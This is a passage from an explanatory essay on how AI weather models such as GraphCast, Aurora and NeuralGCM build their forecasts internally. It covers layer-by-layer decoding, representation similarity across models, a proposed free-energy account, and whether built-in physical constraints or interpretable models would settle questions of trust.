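The decoder was trained only on the final state, however, and earlier layers may store the same information in another form. Suppose the decoder reads (3, −1) as a pressure rise of 3 hPa and a cooling of 1 degree. If an earlier layer stores these two numbers in the opposite order and adds 10 to each, its state is (9, 13), which the decoder reads as a rise of 9 hPa and a warming of 13 degrees. The decoded map is then wrong even though the layer contains the correct information. Training does not prevent this,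 because later layers can undo the change. When the Munich group decoded intermediate states directly, the maps showed traces of the networks' internal grids and some impossibly large values.

Their remedy is a translator, a linear formula that they fit separately for each layer:

X_final ≈ Wᵢ X(i) + bᵢ

In the toy example, b removes the added 10 and W swaps the numbers back. For GraphCast, each translator has about 263,000 adjustable numbers, which are the same at every node. The group fitted the translators on 1,170 six-hour forecasts from 2020, minimising the squared difference between the translated state and the real final state.

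A translator can also do some of the forecasting itself. Suppose an early state held only the pressure change over the past six hours, and the change over the next six hours was usually 80% of that. The translator would multiply by 0.8, and the decoded map would show a forecast that no part of GraphCast had made. An early map therefore shows how much of the final forecast a linear formula can extract from the state, which may be more than the network has computed by then.

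### A rough forecast before the first layer

The group applied the method to GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather. ArchesWeather has a much coarser grid and took about a hundredth as much computation to train as either of the others. They measured errors on 48 forecasts from 2020, relative to a forecast of no change in the weather. The correlations in the table compare the change in weather predicted before the first layer with the change predicted in the finished forecast.

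| | GraphCast | Aurora | ArchesWeather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 16 | 48 | 32 |
| Forecast step | 6 hours | 6 hours | 24 hours |
| Squared error before the first layer, relative to a no-change forecast (most variables) | 30–70% | 50–85% | 60–80% |
| Correlation with the finished forecast, 500 hPa height | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Correlation with the finished forecast, near-surface temperature | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.46 |

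The encoder can explain these results, even though distant nodes have not exchanged any information before the first layer. It combines nearby grid points and two moments in time, which is enough to estimate how fast a weather pattern is moving. For example, if the height of a pressure surface falls by 2 metres for every 100 kilometres eastward, and the pattern moves east at 10 metres per second, it travels 216 kilometres in six hours and the height at a fixed point rises by about 4 metres. This account fits the decoded maps in LMU Munich's *Improved interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2025), where a GraphCast map made without any layers already has sensible height changes along the large waves of the Southern Hemisphere. GraphCast's early success with temperature probably comes from the sunlight data in its input, which help it forecast the daily cycle.

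The Munich group concludes that the encoder and decoder do a substantial part of the forecasting. The translators may account for part of this result, so a useful control would be to fit a linear formula that predicts GraphCast's finished forecast directly from the two input states around each node. If that formula did as well, the early maps would mostly show that six-hour changes are easy to predict.

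After that, the error falls with nearly every layer in all three models. The decline is roughly steady in GraphCast and Aurora, while ArchesWeather improves sharply in its last four layers, where it combines its coarse and fine grids. The variables improve in a similar order across the models. Sea-level pressure and 500 hPa height become accurate early, and humidity improves most in the final layers, probably because it varies over shorter distances.

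### Large patterns first

To find the scale of each layer's correction, the group split the change in the decoded map into waves and calculated the average wavenumber, weighted by the power P in each wave:

centroid = Σ ℓ P(ℓ) / Σ P(ℓ)

For GraphCast's 500 hPa height, the typical wavenumber (the number of waves that fit around the globe) rises from 13 for the forecast without any layers to 71 for the last layer's correction, so the typical wavelength shrinks from about 3,100 kilometres to about 560. The wavenumber rises from 27 to 107 in Aurora and from 12 to 25 in ArchesWeather. Later corrections also change the forecast less. In one forecast for the North Atlantic and Europe, GraphCast's first layers changed heights by up to about 30 metres and its late layers by about 4.

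Part of this pattern could come from the translators. They are trained to minimise squared error, so where an early state leaves the fine detail uncertain, they produce a smooth average, as GraphCast does at long lead times. But Craig's workshop slides report the same progression in the hidden states of three versions of GraphCast, so the pattern is probably real.

The group's explanation is that most of the variation in the atmosphere is in large patterns, so correcting those first reduces the error most. The design of the network matters too. Aurora moves to coarser internal grids partway through and then back to finer ones, and its corrections jump back to larger scales when it reaches the coarsest one.

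### Are the half-finished forecasts balanced?

The group also checked whether wind and height agree partway through the network. They divided the wind that geostrophic balance leaves unexplained by the wind it implies, so a lower ratio means closer agreement. For waves longer than about 2,000 kilometres, the ratio was 0.2 or less from the earliest layers in GraphCast and Aurora, while ArchesWeather started at 0.3 and reached 0.2 only in its final stage. For shorter waves, the ratio fell by about 30% during processing and ended close to the ratio in ERA5.

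For GraphCast and ArchesWeather, the early large-scale balance is weak evidence for the group's interpretation that balance is intrinsic to the forecast. Both models add their predicted change to the input weather, which is already balanced, so a network that predicted no change would also produce a balanced state. Aurora's result is more informative because it predicts the whole state. But the translators could still supply some of Aurora's balance, because geostrophic balance is a linear relation, so an average of balanced states is also balanced. The small-scale result is more interesting because it suggests that early layers add detail that later layers bring into balance.

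### Do different models represent the weather alike?

The three networks differ greatly in design and size but build their forecasts in a similar order. In *The physics of AI weather models*, Craig, Selz and colleagues (2026) ask whether such models have converged on the same description of the atmosphere, and whether it amounts to physical laws different from the usual ones.

One piece of evidence is that AI models' errors are more similar to one another than to those of physics-based models, which the team found by correlating the global errors of five-day forecasts of 500 hPa height. This could simply be because the AI forecasts are all too smooth and so tend to score badly on the same unusually stormy days.

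The other evidence compares hidden states. Researchers can't compare them number by number, because the first number in GraphCast has no counterpart in Aurora. They can ask whether both models treat the same situations as similar. Suppose one model has nearly identical states for two calm days and a very different one for a storm. If the other model does too, their representations agree in this respect, however each one codes it. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) turns this into a score:

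K(n,m) = Xₙ · Xₘ,  L(n,m) = Yₙ · Yₘ

CKA = Σ K̃L̃ / √(Σ K̃² · Σ L̃²)

X and Y are the two models' states for the same situations, K and L measure how similar each pair of states is, and the tildes show that the averages have been subtracted. The score is 1 if the two patterns of similarity match exactly. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, most pairs of states are nearly perpendicular, so comparing them gives little information. Craig's team therefore used a variant, CKNNA, that counts only near neighbours.

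The values appear in Craig and colleagues' workshop slides of the same title, which label them preliminary. They are for single locations in January 2020, with ten neighbours. Different versions of GraphCast scored about 0.95 against each other. GraphCast scored about 0.8 against Aurora in the tropics and 0.5 in the winter middle latitudes. For comparison, the slides give 0.06 to 0.22 for language models against image models.

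However, high scores need careful interpretation, because CKA rises with the number of dimensions even when two representations are unrelated, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. When they corrected for this, most of the reported agreement between language and image models disappeared, but agreement about which items are near neighbours remained, which supports the choice of CKNNA.

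Their correction would also miss a problem with weather data. It shuffles one model's states to estimate the score expected by chance, which assumes that their order doesn't matter. But the weather at one place changes little in six hours, so nearly any network will put consecutive states close together. The daily cycle, which is prominent in the tropics, where the scores were highest, has a similar effect. Shifting one model's record by several days instead of shuffling it would preserve both effects and show how much of the scores of 0.5 or 0.8 they explain.

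### Particles moving downhill

Craig and colleagues go on to propose what the shared description might be. They treat each mesh node as a particle whose position is its list of hidden numbers, so GraphCast has 40,962 particles in a 512-dimensional space. Each layer moves every particle a little, by an amount that depends on the others. With very many thin layers, the motion would follow a differential equation:

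dX/ds = v(X₁, …, X_N, s)

Here s measures depth in the network, not time in the forecast, since the particles' whole path through the network falls within one six-hour step. The particles resemble those of a thin plasma, where each responds to the combined force of all the others without colliding with them.

The team then conjectures that this movement is downhill, in the sense that it steadily lowers a quantity called free energy:

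F = ∫ V(X) dα + ∬ W(X, X′) dα dα′ + ∫ α log α dα

α describes how the particles are distributed. V is the energy of a single particle at its position, W the energy of a pair of particles, and the last term penalises crowding. The finished forecast is the state at the bottom. A one-dimensional version is F = (x − 3)². A particle that starts at 11 and covers half the remaining distance in each layer moves to 7, 5 and 4, so its steps shrink from 4 to 2 to 1. Craig and colleagues expect the large early steps to correspond to large weather patterns, and the order of GraphCast's and Aurora's corrections is consistent with this.

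Some parts of this proposal are much better supported than others. The equation for many thin layers follows from earlier mathematical work, and the particle picture is rigorous for certain toy models. The step to downhill motion assumes that training favours a direct path from the first state to the last, which the slides mark as "not rigorous!". Nobody has worked out W or V for GraphCast, or what the 512 coordinates mean. The corrections would also go from large scales to small if the network simply reduced the biggest errors first, so their order is only weak evidence for the hypothesis.

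A sharper test is to check whether nodes affect each other symmetrically. If one energy function F drives the motion, the effect of node A's state on the update at node B must mirror the effect of B's state on the update at A, because both are the same second derivative of F. GraphCast computes separate messages in each direction along an edge, so its design doesn't guarantee this symmetry. Researchers could calculate both effects in every layer, allowing for a possible rescaling of distances in the hidden space, to see whether training produced the symmetry.

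### Shared physics or shared data?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that as networks improve, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality. If weather models did so, their agreement would be some evidence that they had found real structure in the atmosphere. But nearly all of them were trained on ERA5, so they could also agree because they learned from the same record, including its errors.

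*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) could separate these causes better because its 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins learned from different datasets. Models of materials became more alike as their energy predictions improved. On familiar kinds of material, though, two models of different designs trained on the same data resembled each other more than two models of the same design trained on different data. On unfamiliar structures, nearly all the models performed poorly while representing almost the same incomplete information, so models can agree closely even where all of them are wrong.

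GraphCast and Aurora both started from ERA5, and the January 2020 comparison used ordinary weather, where shared data would matter most. It would be better to compare either model with GraphDOP, an ECMWF network trained only on observations. If the situations that have similar internal states in GraphCast also had similar states in GraphDOP, ERA5 could not be the reason.

Similar representations also don't guarantee similar behaviour. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) tested FourCastNet, Aurora, GraphCast and Prithvi WxC in 60-day forecasts. Partway through, the researchers supplied perfect values of temperature, wind or pressure and checked whether each model used them to correct its other variables. The models behaved very differently. Two general-purpose models spread the corrections sensibly, even in the tropics, where scientists had long assumed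 this mostly fails. *The Perception-Physics Paradox* (2026) argues more generally that two models can share a "language" that is not grounded in physical reality.

### A different calculation can still be right

A network that does not solve the textbook equations might still be doing valid physics, because different calculations can give the same answer. For example, someone can multiply a number by 24 using long multiplication, or multiply it by 25 and subtract the number once. Meteorologists have also long had more than one way to calculate the weather. The first computer forecasts, in 1950, followed the spin of the air at a single level and left out temperature and moisture, which was a legitimate approximation for large weather patterns.

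Tempest and colleagues suggest that weather models may use relationships that people have not yet discovered. The textbook relationships can certainly be learned from data. WSINDy, an algorithm described in Eos that searches data for equations, recovered known laws of atmospheric physics from a global dataset that combines observations with a model. Some of that physics presumably came from the model, as it does in ERA5. But training a network to minimise forecast error does not require it to represent the laws in the form people use, and a shortcut may produce better forecasts. For example, *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* describes networks that forecast well without a butterfly effect.

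So a network shouldn't have to follow the same steps as a physics-based model, but requiring it to respond to changes in the same way is much easier to defend. If extra moisture in one place would really strengthen a storm, any correct calculation has to show that, and a sensitivity measures the response whatever steps produced it. GraphCast's odd response to a wind change at one point in the jet stream is therefore still a fault, even if its internal calculation is a legitimate alternative to the equations.

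Knowing the steps would still be useful, because nobody can test how a network responds to every possible state of the atmosphere. If Craig and colleagues could find the free energy and show that GraphCast follows it, mathematicians could start to derive guarantees like those a physics-based model gets from its built-in conservation laws, or find the conditions in which such guarantees fail.

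## Would building physics into the model settle the matter?

Building a physical law into a network ensures only that its forecasts obey that law, exactly or approximately. The parts that still learn from data can fail in the same ways as GraphCast. But the added physics often helps, especially in long forecasts and unfamiliar conditions.

Designers can add physics in three ways. A soft constraint is a penalty in the training loss for forecasts that break a physical law. A hard constraint builds the law into the model so that every forecast satisfies it, usually by calculating some outputs from the others. A hybrid model solves the equations for the large-scale flow and learns the rest.

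### One law imposed in two ways

Subramaniam, Durran and colleagues (2025), in *Imposing the Fundamental Dynamical Constraint of Hydrostatic Balance*, tried both kinds of constraint on a small data-driven network. Hydrostatic balance ties the thickness of a layer of air to its temperature. For the hard constraint, the network still predicted the heights of the pressure surfaces, but it no longer predicted temperatures above 850 hPa. Those came from

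T₂ = 2g(Z₂ − Z₁) / [R ln(p₁/p₂)] − T₁

Here T₁ and T₂ are the temperatures at the bottom and top of a layer, slightly adjusted for humidity, and Z₁ and Z₂ are the heights there. The calculation starts at 850 hPa and works upwards, using each layer's T₂ as the T₁ of the next.

This failed because the errors were too large. If the network makes the layer between 850 and 700 hPa 10 metres too thick, T₂ comes out 3.5 degrees too high. Because of the minus sign, the next temperature up is then 3.5 degrees too low and the one after that 3.5 degrees too high, even if every other layer is right. The formula also assumes that temperature changes steadily between levels, which is a poor approximation with only six levels.

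For the soft constraint, the network predicted every variable again, and the researchers trained it further with a penalty on the imbalance r, the gap between a layer's average temperature and the one its thickness implies:

f(r) = (r/α)² / (1 + e^(1 − (r/α)²))

Because of the tolerance α, the loss barely penalizes small imbalances. An imbalance of α/2 gives a penalty of 0.08, and one of 3α gives about 9. Some tolerance is necessary because ERA5 itself looks unbalanced when the balance is calculated on so few levels, so no network could both match ERA5 and balance perfectly.

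The strictest of three versions did best. Within a few days, the imbalance in its lowest two layers fell from about 0.7 degrees to less than 0.05. Its error in the height of the 850 hPa surface reached 60 metres about a day later than the unconstrained network's. Accuracy improved only after 7 to 10 days, and the heights of the 500 and 250 hPa surfaces were less accurate after one step than without the constraint. Subramaniam and colleagues conclude that the size of a one-step error matters less than whether it pushes the forecast out of balance.

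Smoothing might explain some of the improvement, because the anomaly correlation improved only modestly. Comparing energy spectra would show whether it does. A ten-day forecast of Hurricane Irma is evidence against smoothing, since the constrained network made the winds east of the eye slightly stronger. The network also removed a patch of strong wind northwest of the eye that the pressure pattern could not have supported.

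Hard constraints can work for other laws. *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence* (O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes three networks that Tom Beucler's team trained to imitate convection in a climate model. One had no constraints, one was penalised for violating conservation of energy and water, and one had layers that enforced conservation. The unconstrained network was the most accurate in the climate it was trained on, although it typically violated the conservation laws by about 20 watts per square metre. In a climate 4 degrees warmer, its violations grew to roughly 550 watts per square metre, and both constrained networks were more accurate than it was.

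### A network inside an equation solver

The main hybrid is Google's NeuralGCM, which Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate*. Its dynamical core solves the equations for wind, temperature, surface pressure and water on a grid of 0.7, 1.4 or 2.8 degrees. A neural network estimates the effect of everything the core leaves out, such as clouds, radiation and rain:

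rate of change = equations + network

The network handles one vertical column of air at a time and uses the same parameters everywhere on Earth. It receives the state of the column, how that state varies horizontally, the sunlight, the sea-surface temperature and the sea ice. Weather can therefore travel between columns only through the equations, which rules out six-hour links like the one between Australia and Spain that GraphCast's design allows.

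Modellers trained the networks in earlier hybrids separately from the solver, and the hybrids often became unstable once the two were combined. NeuralGCM's solver is differentiable, so Kochkov and colleagues could train the network inside it, on forecasts of up to five days.

In 732 forecasts from 2020, NeuralGCM and GraphCast had the lowest errors over the first one to three days. An ensemble version of NeuralGCM beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on almost every variable and lead time. However, the comparison used a 1.5-degree grid, which hides the fine detail that a coarse model lacks. NeuralGCM's fields were sharper than GraphCast's but blurrier than HRES's. The built-in equations may not fully explain the advantage over GraphCast, because the training loss also rewarded a realistic energy spectrum and did not penalize misplaced small features at longer lead times.

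### Unseen years, warmer oceans and a heatwave

Kochkov and colleagues also tested versions of both models trained on data up to 2017. GraphCast's errors tended to grow with each later year from 2018 to 2022, while NeuralGCM's showed no clear trend. This suggests that the solver helps when conditions differ from the training data, but five years of climate change is a small shift.

Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*, tested NeuralGCM on 526 winter storms that formed near Japan. The model reproduced the storms' development well for two days, but by the third day its simulated storms were 50–63% too large and intense. In long simulations that did not start from observed storms, its storms were about as realistic as those of physics-based climate models.

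The team then made the ocean uniformly warmer. In physics-based models, the air near the surface warms by about 1.05 degrees for each degree of ocean warming. The ratio in NeuralGCM was 0.97 when the ocean was 2 degrees warmer, but only 0.75 when it was 4 degrees warmer. The researchers expected some shortfall because the model does not simulate how land responds. Its rainfall increased by about 4% per degree, close to the 3.4% in the physics-based models. But its southern jet stream moved towards the equator rather than towards the pole, as it does in the physics-based models.

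NeuralGCM also cooled the tropical lower stratosphere too much, which the team calls "likely nonphysical". Over the period ERA5 covers, the surface warmed while the lower stratosphere cooled, mainly because carbon dioxide increased and ozone declined. NeuralGCM receives neither gas as an input, so it probably learned to associate a warm ocean with a cold stratosphere. The equation solver did not prevent this because the error came from the learned part of the model.

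Missing processes matter for heatwaves too. In June 2021, Lytton in Canada reached 49.6 °C, 4.6 degrees above the previous national record. Whittaker and Di Luca (2025), in *Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models*, found that NeuralGCM's forecast eight days ahead was about 6 degrees too cool at the peak. Forecasts two to six days ahead captured the heatwave, but most were still a few degrees too cool. Dry soil had made the heat worse, and NeuralGCM does not simulate soil. Whittaker and Di Luca note that an earlier paper, *Testing NeuralGCM's capability to simulate future heatwaves* (2024), also found that the model's heat was too weak because it lacked such feedbacks.

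Solving the equations does not guarantee stability either. Only 22 of Kochkov's 37 forty-year simulations ran to the end. In *Advancing Seasonal Prediction of Tropical Cyclone Activity* (Zhang, Rao and colleagues, 2025), about 10% of the five-month runs with built-in randomness developed spurious waves, mostly in the tropics. For long runs, researchers now add a hard constraint to the hybrid that keeps the global average surface pressure fixed.

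### Hybrids that let the network steer

The hybrids in the 2024 comparison project divide the work the other way round, because a data-driven forecast steers a physics-based model. At every step, the physics-based model adds a term to its equations for waves longer than 2,000 or 2,500 kilometres:

(x_AI − x) / τ

x is the model's own value, x_AI is the data-driven forecast and τ is 6 or 12 hours. If nothing else changed, about 37% of the gap between x and x_AI would remain after time τ.

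McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues found that the Canadian and British hybrids had temperature errors close to those of ECMWF's physics-based model, the best in its class. The hybrids also produce all the fields that weather services need. But the Canadian hybrid's temperatures drifted colder with lead time, as did those of the data-driven model guiding it. A physics-based model that gets its large-scale weather from a network can pick up the network's errors, so researchers would still need to check what the network depends on.

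### Should forecasters use only models they can understand?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) proposes avoiding the need for explanation by using models that people can interpret directly. She argues that an explanation cannot match a black box perfectly, because if it did, people could use the explanation and discard the black box. If an explanation is right 90% of the time, users do not know which 10% of cases it gets wrong. She also calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. In her main example, a model with three simple rules predicted whether defendants would reoffend about as accurately as a commercial tool with more than 130 inputs.

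Rudin's argument about faithfulness applies best to explanations that are simplified copies of a model. A gradient is different because it gives the network's exact response to a very small change. But it is an incomplete explanation, as Rudin also points out. In one of her examples, the maps explaining why an image might show a husky and why it might show a flute look nearly identical.

The usual reply is that no fully interpretable model forecasts the weather as well as the best opaque ones. Rudin's evidence comes mostly from problems with a modest number of meaningful inputs, whereas GraphCast takes in hundreds of millions of numbers. Even in the invented climate, a linear regression was far less accurate than a neural network. Physics-based models come closest to being interpretable competitors, but no one can follow all of their calculations either. Kochkov and colleagues count 376,578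 lines of code in NOAA's atmospheric model and 5,417 in GraphCast.

This reply is compatible with the rule Rudin proposes, which would ban a black box only where an interpretable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a version in which the user of the black box has to prove that no such model exists. If physics-based models count as interpretable, the rule would allow GraphCast for routine forecasts, but not for the record-breaking weather of 2020, which HRES predicted better. It would also allow WeatherNext 2 for record heat, since that model beat the physics-based ensemble in 2022. Weather centres already run both types of model, so they could apply such a rule separately to each kind of warning.

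Explanation methods also have a practical advantage. Developers replace weather models quickly, and Higgs and colleagues point out that researchers can often apply the same methods to a new model as soon as it appears.

### Finding the faulty part

O'Loughlin and colleagues want machine learning to borrow a habit from climate modelling. They distinguish three kinds of understanding:

- **Instrumental understanding** means knowing how well a model performs.
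- **Statistical understanding** means knowing how its outputs relate to its inputs, which is what most explanation methods provide.
- **Component-level understanding** means knowing which part of the model causes a success or an error.

Climate modellers have often achieved component-level understanding. In the 1990s, several atmospheric models implied that the ocean carried heat the wrong way in the Southern Hemisphere. Peter Gleckler and colleagues suspected the clouds. When they replaced the models' cloud effects on radiation with observed ones, the implied heat transport was towards the pole. More recently, a climate model became unstable when researchers used it to simulate the last ice age. They fixed the problem by going back to the previous cloud scheme, which helped them trace it to wrongly specified particle concentrations.

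Such successes have limits, because the parts of a climate model interact and an error may not belong to any one of them.

Researchers have sometimes traced a neural network's error in the same way. Early versions of FourCastNet broke down in forecasts longer than about ten days. Its designers suspected the Fourier transform, which treats the globe as a flat map that repeats in both directions and so handles the poles badly. They replaced it with spherical harmonics, and the new model, SFNO, stayed stable for up to a year. An attribution map could not have revealed this problem, because it relates outputs only to inputs. But knowing why SFNO is stable does not show whether it uses moisture correctly.

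O'Loughlin and colleagues prefer hard constraints to penalties because researchers then know which part of the network makes the law hold. Knowing this makes the model easier to understand, but it isn't evidence that the model forecasts better, since Beucler's penalised network also did well in the warmer climate.

### What a built-in law leaves open

A conservation law rules out some forecasts but doesn't determine which of the remaining ones is right. Suppose evaporation adds 4 millimetres of water to a column of air and no water enters or leaves sideways. A forecast of 3 millimetres of rain and 1 millimetre of extra vapour conserves water, and so does a forecast of 1 millimetre of rain and 3 of extra vapour, but at most one of them can be right. Zhang, Rao and colleagues report that ACE2, a data-driven climate model that conserves dry air and water globally, still responds unrealistically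 to ocean temperatures and carbon dioxide levels outside its training data.

A hybrid model also needs explaining. NeuralGCM's users can separate the effect of the equations from that of the network, but the network combines the effects of clouds, radiation and turbulence in one output. Users cannot even separate rain from evaporation, because the network predicts only their combined effect on the column. The network parts are also the likely source of the noise in NeuralGCM's sensitivities.

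But that network should be much easier to explain than GraphCast. It takes in several hundred numbers for each column, so researchers could change each input in turn and compare the responses with those of a detailed cloud simulation. They could start with the oversized storms. Chen, Leung and colleagues suggest a version of NeuralGCM that lets researchers switch off the learned part and test the core alone, which would help show whether the error comes from the network or from solving the equations on such a coarse grid.
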